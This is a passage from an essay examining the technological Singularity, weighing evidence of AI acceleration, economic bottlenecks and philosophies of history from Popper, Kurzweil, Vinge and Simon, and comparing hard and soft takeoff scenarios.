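- **Bottlenecks grow faster than innovations.** Each new idea takes more time and effort than the last, and technology stagnates.
- **Bottlenecks and innovations grow at the same rate.** Problems get harder, but new ideas keep pace and progress is steady.
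- **Innovations grow faster than bottlenecks.** Each innovation makes the next one cheaper, and progress feeds on itself. Fisher and Severini call this the Singularity case, and both Kurzweil's law and the intelligence explosion belong here.

The model organises the dispute but does not settle it, because nobody has a common unit for counting bottlenecks and innovations. The third case is also too broad, since progress could speed up for decades and then level off without an intelligence explosion. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that a world can move from one case to another.

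### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence of acceleration today comes from AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, METR's estimate was almost five hours, which implies a doubling time of under four months.

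This is acceleration in the strong sense. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than twenty, but models have improved since. The larger limitation is that METR's tasks are tidy, with clear criteria for success, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

AI made the same leap in mathematics. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system performed at silver-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in 2025 systems from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. The long-standing problems that OpenAI's Astra worked on in 2026 were far harder. These achievements can't be measured on a common scale, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them, but going from school contests to open research problems in two years is very fast.

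AI's contribution to AI research is harder to judge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. This is evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole research process, but it does not show how much AI speeds up human researchers by writing code and running experiments. A partial speed-up is enough for acceleration. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself, so the people closest to the work have not settled the question either.

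Computing hardware, Kurzweil's original example, is doing less well. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The annual growth rate rose from about 71% to 87% and then 100%, so growth was accelerating in the strong sense. Computing is still getting cheaper, but it has fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023, and his own data were lower by a factor of a hundred, or between six and seven doublings.

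National productivity figures show no takeoff. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and about half as fast from 2007 to 2019. During the AI boom it has been growing by somewhat more than 2% a year, better than in the 2010s but well within the historical range. Most other industrialised countries have had a slowdown lasting decades. Each year's gain in output per hour can still be larger than it was in the 1950s, but that is acceleration only in the weak sense. The main quantities compare as follows:

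| Quantity | Are yearly gains growing? | Is the percentage rate rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | Yes | Yes, on 2025 figures |
| Computing per dollar | Yes | Apparently not since the 2000s |
| American output per hour | Yes, over the long run | No, below its post-war rate |
| World population | No, not since about 1990 | No, not since the 1960s |
| Growth per researcher | No, it is falling | No |

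### Why fast AI has not made a fast economy

People who see acceleration under way can reply that the economy will catch up. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies expect a century's worth of progress within a few years. The three researchers agree that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they disagree that this will bring progress so soon, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast progress comes.

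Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four for discovery and eight for trials. Even if AI cut discovery to nothing, the drug would still take eight years, and a better AI would not shorten that. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) found the same effect in a simulation, where even an agent that always chose the best experiment needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard trial times as fixed, however, and want to know whether regulators could shorten them, for instance by replacing some trials with computer simulations.

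In *Singularity draft review*, his review of Kurzweil's book, the Australian economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2005) thought that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". He could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader objected that the delay was legal, not technical, since a local publisher or a lawful download would have got him the book much sooner. The correction is fair, and it also supports the point made by Kapoor and colleagues, because the technology existed and institutions held it back.

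Quiggin's more original argument concerns the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when its price falls. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, they spend the same as before, and computing keeps its share of the economy. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half and the share grows. If they buy one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter and the share shrinks.

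The share matters because it determines how much a fast sector adds to overall growth. A sector that grows by 70% a year, as Quiggin says digital communications did from about 1990, adds 3.5 percentage points to growth if it makes up 5% of the economy, but only 0.7 points if it makes up 1%. If the elasticity stays above one, the fast sector's share gradually rises and the whole economy speeds up. If it stays below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues to grow as before. Steady growth of around 3% requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He thought the elasticity might stay close to one if many problems resemble weather forecasting, where each small improvement takes far more computing than the last.

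Quiggin has republished the review twice this autumn because he thinks it applies to AI. In October he titled it *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke doesn't fit well with AI's achievements in mathematics this year, but the economic argument doesn't depend on it. In November he set out two possibilities in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). Superintelligent agents could make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI could transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unaffected. He finds the second "a bit more plausible" at the moment, partly because spending on AI seems to have flattened, but says that nobody can be sure. In the second case, AI could go on accelerating for years without much effect on national growth.

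## Whether history has a direction

Many Singularitarians believe that history as a whole leads towards greater intelligence. This belief is broader than a claim about a trend in computing or output, which describes one quantity over one period. Fisher and Severini list the "directionality of the historical process" among the assumptions shared by people who expect AI to transform society.

Singularitarians seldom present the belief that history has a direction as a rejection of history as mere sequence, though interpreters sometimes do. At the start of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues with scientists who underestimate the pace of change, not with historians who think the past has no overall shape. Good and Yudkowsky need no theory of history for their argument. The belief is clearest in Kurzweil, and not everyone in the movement shares his version.

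### Five views of the past

People who say that history has a shape can mean very different things. World population serves as an example of five views that are easy to confuse:

| View | What it says | Applied to world population |
|---|---|---|
| Bare sequence | Events have causes but no overall shape | It rose in some centuries and fell in others, for different reasons each time |
| Pattern | Similar things recur | Growth repeatedly ends in famine or plague |
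| Direction | Some quantity rises or falls over the long run | Most millennia end with more people than they began with |
| Law | Under certain conditions, a result always follows | Whenever the food supply grows, population grows |
| Purpose | Earlier stages exist for the sake of a goal | It grew so that there would be enough people to create science |

History could follow a pattern or a law without having a direction. The tides rise and fall in a regular pattern, and the law of gravity keeps planets in orbits that repeat. A chart of milestones that get closer together is at most evidence of a direction. To show that a law governs the acceleration, Kurzweil would also have to identify the conditions under which milestones must come closer together. To show that history has a purpose, he would need evidence that earlier events happened for the sake of later ones.

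### The case for mere sequence

The Oxford historian H. A. L. Fisher gave the best-known statement of the bare-sequence view in the preface to *A History of Europe* (1935). He wrote that wiser people had found a plot or a rhythm in history, but that he could see only one emergency following another. Myres (1935) reviewed the first volume in *The Genesis of Europe* and quoted Fisher's one safe rule for historians, which was to accept "the play of the contingent and the unforeseen". An event is contingent if it could easily have turned out differently.

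Myres mentions some of the moments at which H. A. L. Fisher wondered what might have been. One is the death at sea in 1290 of the Maid of Norway, the seven-year-old heir to the Scottish throne, who was due to marry the heir to the English one. No general theory of history could have predicted her illness, yet if she had survived the voyage, the two crowns might have come together three centuries earlier than they did.

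The American historian Edward Cheyney collected similar cases in a 1923 address. He described how one king's passion set off the English Reformation, and how the Huns threw what was left of the Roman Empire into confusion. Another American, William Roscoe Thayer, suspected that historians create the patterns they find. He complained of literary historians who took six or eight writers of one generation and assumed some hidden evolutionary link between them, and the same objection can be made to lists of milestones.

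These arguments are strong against history having laws or a purpose, but weaker against its having a direction. H. A. L. Fisher himself thought progress was a plain fact of history, but not a law of nature, since one generation can lose what another has gained. He also didn't always follow his own rule. Otte (2026), in *‘Full of Ghosts’*, finds a subtle, vaguely Hegelian influence in his work and quotes his remark that "the inexorable logic of history" compelled Napoleon to fight.

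Cheyney told his stories of accident to argue against explaining history that way. He then proposed six laws of history, one of which was that governments tend to come under the control of all their people. Italy was already an exception, because Mussolini had taken power there the year before.

Accidents also matter less in technology than in politics. Nobody could take the Maid of Norway's place, but Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, and Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. If Darwin had drowned on the *Beagle* voyage, biologists would probably have had the theory at about the same time. Most of H. A. L. Fisher's examples come from wars, dynasties and religion, so they are poor evidence about whether useful knowledge accumulates.

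### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil gives the fullest Singularitarian account of a direction in history. He defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order", which for him includes chemistry and technology as well as life. He divides it into six epochs, each of which uses the previous epoch's way of handling information to create a new one:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms and molecules form after the Big Bang, and their structure holds information.
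2. **Biology.** Molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of what has worked.
3. **Brains.** Animals store and process information in patterns of nerve cells, and humans eventually learn to think in abstract models.
4. **Technology.** Humans put information into machines. By Kurzweil's figures, the most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computing capacity doubles roughly every year.
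5. **The merger of technology and human intelligence.** The Singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

*The singularity of Raymond Kurzweil as a vision of history* interprets Kurzweil's scheme as a philosophy of history in which the amount of information in the universe keeps growing. This philosophy has a pattern (the shrinking gaps between milestones), a direction (the growth of order) and a law (the law of accelerating returns).

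It is less clear whether Kurzweil's account also contains a purpose. He calls the last epoch the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. Fisher and Severini write that he describes the spread of order as the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, but this overstates the passage they cite, where he says only that he has tried to understand the meaning and purpose of the upheaval he has witnessed. He also warns that the Singularity will make people better able to act on their destructive impulses, so "its full story has not yet been written".

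The six-epoch scheme is weak evidence for a law of history. The first four epochs are history and the last two are forecasts, so the record contains only three transitions, all on one planet. Nobody could have written the list on a planet where one of those transitions had failed. Even if only one planet in a billion got from chemistry to technology, every historian in the universe would live on a planet that had, and would see an unbroken rise.

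Kurzweil makes the problem worse by arguing that humans are probably alone in the universe, since an older technological civilisation would by now have spread far enough for people to notice it. If he is right, matter has not reached the sixth epoch anywhere else within view. Some civilisation has to be first, but many planets are billions of years older than Earth. If a law moved them all in the same direction, it would be surprising for Earth to be ahead.

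### Hegel, Teilhard and big history

The historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with two earlier thinkers in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel saw history as the process by which spirit comes to know itself and to be free through stages of conflict. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought evolution leads to ever greater complexity and consciousness and will converge on a final unity, the Omega Point. According to Bess, all three treat the universe as if it were an acorn growing into an oak, with its end built in from the start.

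Teilhard is a much closer match for Kurzweil than Hegel is, because his story also runs from matter through life and thought to a universe full of mind. The most important difference here between Hegel and Kurzweil is over forecasting, which is Kurzweil's main aim. Hegel didn't use his scheme to make forecasts because he thought that philosophy understands an age only as the age is ending.

Fisher and Severini, who cite the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, report strong similarities to Teilhard but only a "possible direct historical link". Influence could plausibly have passed through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a friend of Teilhard's and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. But the similarities don't prove influence, because two people who start from evolution and ask where it is heading could easily reach similar answers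 on their own.

Big history tells the story of everything from the Big Bang to the present. *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization* quotes David Christian, one of its pioneers, as aiming for a "grand unified story". Big historians commonly divide this story into eight "thresholds" of rising complexity, such as the first stars, life and farming. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev points out that the Singularity hypothesis seems to give a fairly exact date, about 2045, for a ninth. Korotayev works from the milestones that Kurzweil and Modis compiled, so Kurzweil's influence on big historians is documented in this case.

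Many big historians are more cautious than Kurzweil. Patomäki (2019), in *Mythopoetic imagination as a source of critique and reconstruction*, describes the field as developing a creation myth for a globalised world, one that has to agree with science and stay open to revision. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, warn that a trend towards a singularity doesn't mean one will happen, and mention the collapse of society on Easter Island. The warning is sound, but the example is doubtful, because geneticists reported in 2024 that ancient DNA from the island showed no sign of a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

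Bess's main objection to a vision like Kurzweil's is that it is metaphysical. (Other critics go further and call it religious.) To confirm or refute it, a person would have to stand outside history and see both its beginning and what it develops into. The objection is correct about the claim that history has a purpose, since a believer can describe any event, even a catastrophe, as a detour on the way to the goal. But it doesn't apply to Kurzweil's nearer-term claims, such as what $1,000 of computing will do by a certain year, because anyone can check them.

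Bess's better argument is that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. In October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war. If a few decisions that month could have ended the rise of technology, no law guaranteed that rise. Bess concludes that humanity probably faces hard choices rather than a fixed destiny.

Bess's arithmetic is less convincing. Kurzweil wrote that twenty years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000 would take fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. Bess keeps halving the time until, at the fifteenth step, the whole progress of the twentieth century takes eight hours, which he calls absurd. But Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which doesn't halve the time at each step. The first three steps take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months. That is still extraordinary, but the growth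 Bess refutes is faster than the growth Kurzweil assumed.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper used the name "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which people can predict its future course. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out an argument against it in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
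2. People cannot predict the future growth of their knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore they cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Singularitarians can hardly deny Popper's first premise, that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, because they expect new knowledge to change everything. His second premise is that we cannot predict how knowledge will grow. His simplest reason for it is that nobody can know today what they will first discover tomorrow, because if they knew it, they would already have discovered it.

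Nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but it is sometimes possible to predict that someone will make it. A person can predict that mathematicians will find a larger prime number within twenty years without knowing the number. Similarly, a forecaster can expect engineers to build a superintelligence without knowing how it will work. However, Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, while nobody has proved that engineers can build a superintelligence.

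Unpredictable knowledge rules out a prediction only if that knowledge could change the thing predicted. A ship's captain cannot predict the weather a month ahead, and weather affects her voyage, but she may still be able to predict that she will reach New York by then. Popper accepted that his argument applied only as far as new knowledge could influence events, and he allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions.

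Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend is a fact about what has happened so far, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, and he warned that a trend could change within a decade even after lasting for thousands of years. Less than ten years after the book came out, world population growth stopped being hyperbolic.

Popper also doubted laws of history because history happens only once. Someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, cannot predict from that that it will turn into a butterfly.

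Together these arguments make a strong case against a law of history. Kurzweil writes that "exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process", but he supports this universal claim about the growth of knowledge with the history of one planet. A conditional claim is still reasonable, such as that computing will keep getting cheaper if companies keep investing and chips stay well short of their physical limits. A forecast can also include a date, but it is only as good as the assumption that the conditions will last until then. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity also depended on discoveries about intelligence that nobody had made in 2005.

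Popper aimed his argument mainly at Marxism, but defenders of Marx thought it did not apply to him. One objection, described in Mises Wire, is that Marx wrote about tendencies, not inevitable outcomes. In a 1959 reply, *Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse asked who had ever held the view that Popper attacked. Popper's argument applies better to Kurzweil than to Marx, because Kurzweil names a law, extends it to the whole universe and derives dates from it.

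Vinge's idea of an event horizon resembles Popper's second premise, but Vinge applies it only after greater-than-human minds exist. Popper would have asked why the horizon begins there, since people have never been able to foresee what they would learn.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity between what Popper called "technological prediction" and "prophecy". A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, while an account of how to build a shelter that will withstand it is a technological prediction. Predictions of the Singularity resemble both, because the people who make them may also be building it.

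The systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks makes a similar charge from within big history. According to Fisher and Severini, he accuses Kurzweil and others of unscientific historicism because their models are too weak to support their conclusions. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper 2020), a review of the book containing Snooks's chapter, reports that Snooks finds an exponential trend in history rather than a hyperbolic one, which would mean there is no singular date to calculate.

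But unlike Popper, Snooks wants big historians to uncover the "laws of life" and make useful predictions about the future, as he argues in *Big History or Big Theory?* He objects to the way Singularitarians look for a law, whereas Popper thought there was no such law to find.

### Farming, lost skills and long standstills

Comparing societies that had no contact with one another comes close to an experiment on whether history has a direction. People took up farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. They all did so within roughly the last 11,500 years, although modern humans have existed for about 300,000. If farming had been a lucky accident, so many separate groups would have been very unlikely to start it in so short a time.

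Separate societies probably began farming because they all experienced the warmer, steadier climate that followed the end of the last ice age about 11,700 years ago. But no one farmed during an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, so people probably also needed skills that they had acquired since. This supports a conditional trend, in which people with enough skill and a stable climate eventually start to farm, but it doesn't establish when they will start. Farming began in the Middle East some 6,000 years earlier than in eastern North America, so a forecaster who knew that it was coming could still have been wrong about the date by thousands of years.

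The evidence for a direction is strongest for the early steps and weaker for those nearest to AI. Writing also began separately in Mesopotamia, China and Central America. But the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and spread before any other society could have produced its own. China had printing, gunpowder and a large coal-burning iron industry by about 1100, but did not industrialise. Modern science and electronic computers also developed among societies that were already in contact.

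Lost technologies are evidence that history is contingent. The Greeks stopped writing around 1200 BC and went without it for about four centuries. About a thousand years after they stopped writing, Greeks built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon. Archaeologists know of nothing as complex from the next thousand years. In isolated Tasmania, people stopped making bone tools and catching fish.

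Tasmania may have lost skills because a small population has few experts to learn from, so a skill can die with the people who have it. If that is right, losses also depend on conditions such as population size, and eight billion people with many copies of their knowledge are much less likely to suffer them. But a connected world is more exposed to disasters that strike everywhere at once, such as a nuclear war.

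There have also been very long standstills. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for more than a million years. Kurzweil says that the exponential trends of a thousand years ago were so flat that they "looked like no trend at all", which could also explain this earlier standstill. He may be right, but if his law predicts long standstills, it is hard to see what evidence from the distant past could count against it.

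Useful knowledge has tended to accumulate over tens of thousands of years, even in regions that had no contact with each other, but it often hasn't accumulated over a few centuries in any one place. Forecasts of the Singularity cover decades, and the long record is least helpful for periods that short.

### How much direction a Singularitarian needs

A Singularitarian can believe that history has far less direction than Kurzweil claims. They need only believe that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, that knowledge of how to build it will keep growing, and that nothing will stop the work before it succeeds. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two conditions, that current technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both likely but neither certain.

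Fisher and Severini call this position weak transformationalism, the belief that a radical AI-driven transformation is probable, as opposed to strong transformationalism, the belief that it is inevitable. The weak position depends only on a conditional trend in one field, lasting perhaps a few more decades. METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can complete are much better evidence for such a trend than any list of milestones that starts with the Big Bang. Popper's argument and the events of 1962 count against the strong position, which requires something like a law.

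Working for a Singularity doesn't require believing that history has a direction. Yudkowsky defines a Singularitarian in terms of increasing the *chance* of a Singularity, which makes sense only if it might not happen. H. A. L. Fisher could have accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible and still seen no pattern in history, since the explosion would have been one more unforeseen emergency. The theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon goes further and treats the Singularity as an unprecedented change that would not continue any earlier direction.

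## The Singularity as a break in history

Some people reject the view of history as mere sequence without believing in a curve. They think history is heading for a break, after which the past will no longer be a guide. H. A. L. Fisher's emergencies took people by surprise, but historians could explain each one afterwards in familiar terms, such as ambition, faith or bad weather. After a break, those terms would no longer explain events. Vinge gave the Singularity movement this idea, and Simon has built a theory of history around it.

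### Vinge's horizon

Vinge argued mostly by analogy. With the premise about prediction that Yudkowsky later spelled out, his event-horizon argument has five steps:

1. To predict which choice an intelligent agent will make, a person has to work out what the agent would work out, and so needs comparable intelligence.
2. People will create minds far more intelligent than their own.
3. Those minds will then make the choices that drive progress.
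4. So people cannot predict the choices that drive progress.
5. Trends in human history reflect human choices, so nobody can extend them past the point where other minds take over.

For the third step, Vinge compared thinking with natural selection. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that did this far faster still would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals.

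As evidence for this conclusion, he pointed to science-fiction writers, who had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations ended at "an opaque wall across the future", and even interplanetary empires lay behind it. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because a novelist needs characters whose motives readers can share and a forecaster may need much less.

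The argument depends on minds that are better than human ones, not only faster. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would give a dog's mind any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind. He expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate person might no longer apply.

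The argument's name comes from black holes. The Long Now Foundation describes the event horizon as the region where light disappears from our universe, and the singularity as the extremely dense point at the centre. Astronomers cannot see past an event horizon, but they can measure a black hole's mass and predict the orbits of the stars around it, so the metaphor allows for some knowledge.

Vinge also came to allow that we can know something about what follows the Singularity. In an interview with the journalist Kevin Kelly in the early 1990s, which Elon University has archived, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he said only that what comes after is "less knowable" than what came before. The later claim is much easier to defend, but it makes the limit on what we can know a matter of degree.

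### What a losing chess player can foresee

Suppose a club player faces a world-class chess program. If she could always name its next move, she could play those moves herself and would be as strong as the program. So the first step of the argument holds for exact moves, but she can still predict that she will lose. Under the standard rating formula, her expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

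where d is the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 400 points gives her about 9%, and a gap of 800 gives her 1%. The stronger the program, the harder its moves are to predict and the easier the result.

She can predict the result because she knows the rules and knows that the program is trying to win. If her opponent were a grandmaster who sometimes lets beginners win, the rating gap would be a much less reliable guide. To make similar predictions about superhuman minds, a forecaster would have to know what they want and what limits they face.

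In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge, and two of them dealt with these questions. Bostrom argued that people will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and that it will then reshape the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values its creators might plausibly choose and work out where each would lead. Bostrom admitted that the creators might make a mistake, and that it can be hard to predict what future even a known goal would produce. For instance, nobody knows what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like. The first problem is more serious, because developers still cannot reliably give an AI exactly the aims they intend.

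The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can discover limits on machines they cannot yet imagine. In 1982 two groups of researchers, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, discovered that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Nielsen also pointed out that a useful prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely.

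Vinge said that humans would understand their successors no better than goldfish understand humans. Hanson rejected the analogy, arguing that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about how different kinds of minds might work. This is a good reason to expect people to understand a superhuman mind's general nature, but it doesn't show that they could foresee what it would do, just as a club chess player can follow a brilliant move once a commentator has explained it but might never have found it herself.

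The philosopher David Roden similarly separates understanding from foresight. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), he considers descendants of humanity, including machines, that might split off and live in ways people cannot understand or judge. He doesn't think this gap in understanding has to be permanent, since people could extend their own minds with technology. But he argues that nobody could anticipate such a split without running simulations so powerful that they might themselves set off a singularity.

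### Development and replacement

In *The Transformation of Historical Time*, Simon (2019) focuses more on the kind of change people expect than on what they can predict. In processual change, something that already exists develops over time but remains the same thing. In evental change, a sudden event creates something with no earlier form, which takes the old subject's place. Women winning the vote was processual, since society developed but remained a human society. The change would be evental if machines took over the direction of events from people, because they would replace humans as the central subject of history.

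In *History Begins in the Future*, Simon (2018) associates processual change with the Enlightenment, whose thinkers saw history as humanity gradually fulfilling its potential. He argues that since the Second World War, Western societies have increasingly expected evental change, from nuclear war, climate catastrophe or technology. His favourite example is the technological singularity, which he describes as a point of no return beyond which humans cannot work out the consequences because they are no longer in control.

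Simon's *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* describes expectations, and he writes that his argument doesn't depend on whether any of these events will happen. His theory therefore cannot be refuted by showing that a Singularity is unlikely, or used as evidence that one is coming.

Simon objects to historians who respond to anything new by finding precedents for it. In *The History Manifesto*, for example, Jo Guldi and David Armitage describe a debate over whether human-caused climate change began 250 years ago, with the steam engine, or as long as 11,000 years ago. Simon thinks the longer history makes an urgent problem seem ordinary. A precedent can have that effect, but it can also be alarming. Vinge thought the closest parallel to the Singularity was the rise of humans among the animals, which was bad for many of the other animals.

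Simon also accepts that people cannot make sense of something completely unfamiliar, so he sees the past, too, as a series of breaks in which one subject replaced another. But then the Singularity would be the latest break in that series, and history would have a pattern after all.

Reviewers disagree about how much of a break Simon has shown. Riebeling (2021), in *Strange Futures, New Subjects*, calls the book groundbreaking but says it raises questions about continuity and rupture that other theorists need to take up. Hauber (2021), in *The Theoretical Past*, complains that Simon engages little with historians' work and prefers examples from popular culture, such as Harry Potter. He thinks Simon's focus on rupture leaves out the more ordinary side of research. He contrasts Simon with the historian Donald Bloxham, who finds the same reasons for writing history recurring since ancient Greece.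 Most of this criticism concerns how historians work, and Simon could accept it without changing his account of the Singularity.

*Critique of nation-state history is still relevant*, a reply to Simon from the University of Oulu, raises a more damaging objection. It agrees that technology and ecology now shape how people imagine the future, but denies that everyone can share one idea of how history moves. Simon's evidence for a shared vision includes films about AI, an experiment with three small robots and a tweet by Elon Musk. These examples show that the idea is popular, but not that it is displacing belief in gradual progress.

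*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, a study of mainly American sources since the 1960s, finds that transhumanists expect a transition with both continuity and radical change. Kurzweil, for example, expects a merger in which the old subject survives inside the new one. Simon concedes that people often mix the two kinds of change.

### Extending a curve past the horizon

Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and dates the Singularity to 2045. Vinge would stop extrapolating around the first date, but Kurzweil continues for another sixteen years to the Singularity, and then far beyond it to the last of his six epochs.

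Vinge's 1993 forecast also relied largely on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he used it only to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. Forecasting only up to the break is consistent, but it leaves a forecaster with little to say about the period that matters most. It also assumes that the trend will hold until the break, although AI may change the pace of research well before it surpasses people.

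The trend might also never lead to a break. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) includes a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so software would improve only steadily while computers grew exponentially faster. Vinge treated the Singularity as one scenario among several, though he considered it the most likely one that wasn't a disaster.

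Another way out is to predict broad constraints beyond the break and leave the details open, as Nielsen suggested. This would save part of Kurzweil's forecast, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. But it wouldn't save his date, because although that limit determines where the curve must end, the pace before then depends on choices that superhuman minds would make.

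Kurzweil's best defence is that the curve has continued through large changes in how people design computers. Hanson observed that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder at the same time. If difficulty and ability keep rising together, which is a guess about minds nobody has yet observed, the curve could pass the human level without a break. But Hanson was arguing against an intelligence explosion, so Kurzweil could use his observation to defend the steady curve only by giving up some of the acceleration he expects.

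The horizon also may not cover everything at once. Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily want or be able to control every part of life, and remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. AI can already solve mathematical problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. This has made the future of mathematics much harder to predict, but hasn't had that effect on predicting the date of the next election.

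### Whether a slow change is still a break

In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a "soft takeoff", which would take years. People might not even agree on when a soft takeoff began or ended. He listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under soft takeoffs. In 1993 Vinge had written of a change "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and in 2005 he still thought a hard takeoff plausible, even likely. But he found it very difficult to be optimistic about one, and compared it to an earthquake or avalanche.

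Several contributors to Hanson's collection expected something slower. Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a one-day wait for a laboratory result would feel like about 2,700 years. He concluded that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, it would change the world gradually.

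Hanson added that a single gain in intelligence produces a single jump in output, not permanently faster growth. An economy with an output of 100 that grows by 3% a year might jump to 150 and then go back to growing by 3%. He is right about a single gain, but an intelligence explosion would consist of many gains, so his point would rule out an explosion only if further gains also became harder to find.

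The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford pointed out that a simple "resistive term" is enough to remove any singularity. Take the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, which starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, and add a resistance that increases as x approaches 100:

dx/dt = 0.02x²(1 − x/100)

With Benford's resistance, the quantity levels off at 100 instead of becoming infinite, so there is no mathematical singularity. But it takes 46 years to rise from 1 to 10 and less than seven more to rise from 10 to 90, and anyone who lived through those seven years could reasonably call them a break in history.

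A slow change can also replace one kind of subject with another. The rise of humankind, Vinge's closest parallel to the Singularity, took at least hundreds of thousands of years and has no agreed starting date. Vinge also imagined a person who lives for thousands of years and has to keep enlarging her mind so that it doesn't turn into a "repeating tape loop". She changes gradually, but she may end up with no fellow-feeling for the person she once was. Simon's distinction between processual and evental change works best when the change is sudden. In her case, every step is processual, yet the result is as strange as anything an evental change could bring.

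Speed matters more for prediction. In a takeoff of 100 hours, forecasters would have no time to learn from their mistakes. In a ten-year takeoff, they could use the first two years to predict the third, and the limit of what they could foresee would keep moving forward. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because what lies beyond it depends on the observer. In a slow transition, forecasts made twenty years ahead could therefore fail while those made one year ahead remained fairly reliable.

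This makes a slow break hard to recognise while it is happening. In 2026 Altman said that the singularity was already under way, while Hassabis said that humanity was only in its foothills. People would probably disagree like this during a soft takeoff, but they could also do so if no break were coming.

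## The claim that people can shape the outcome

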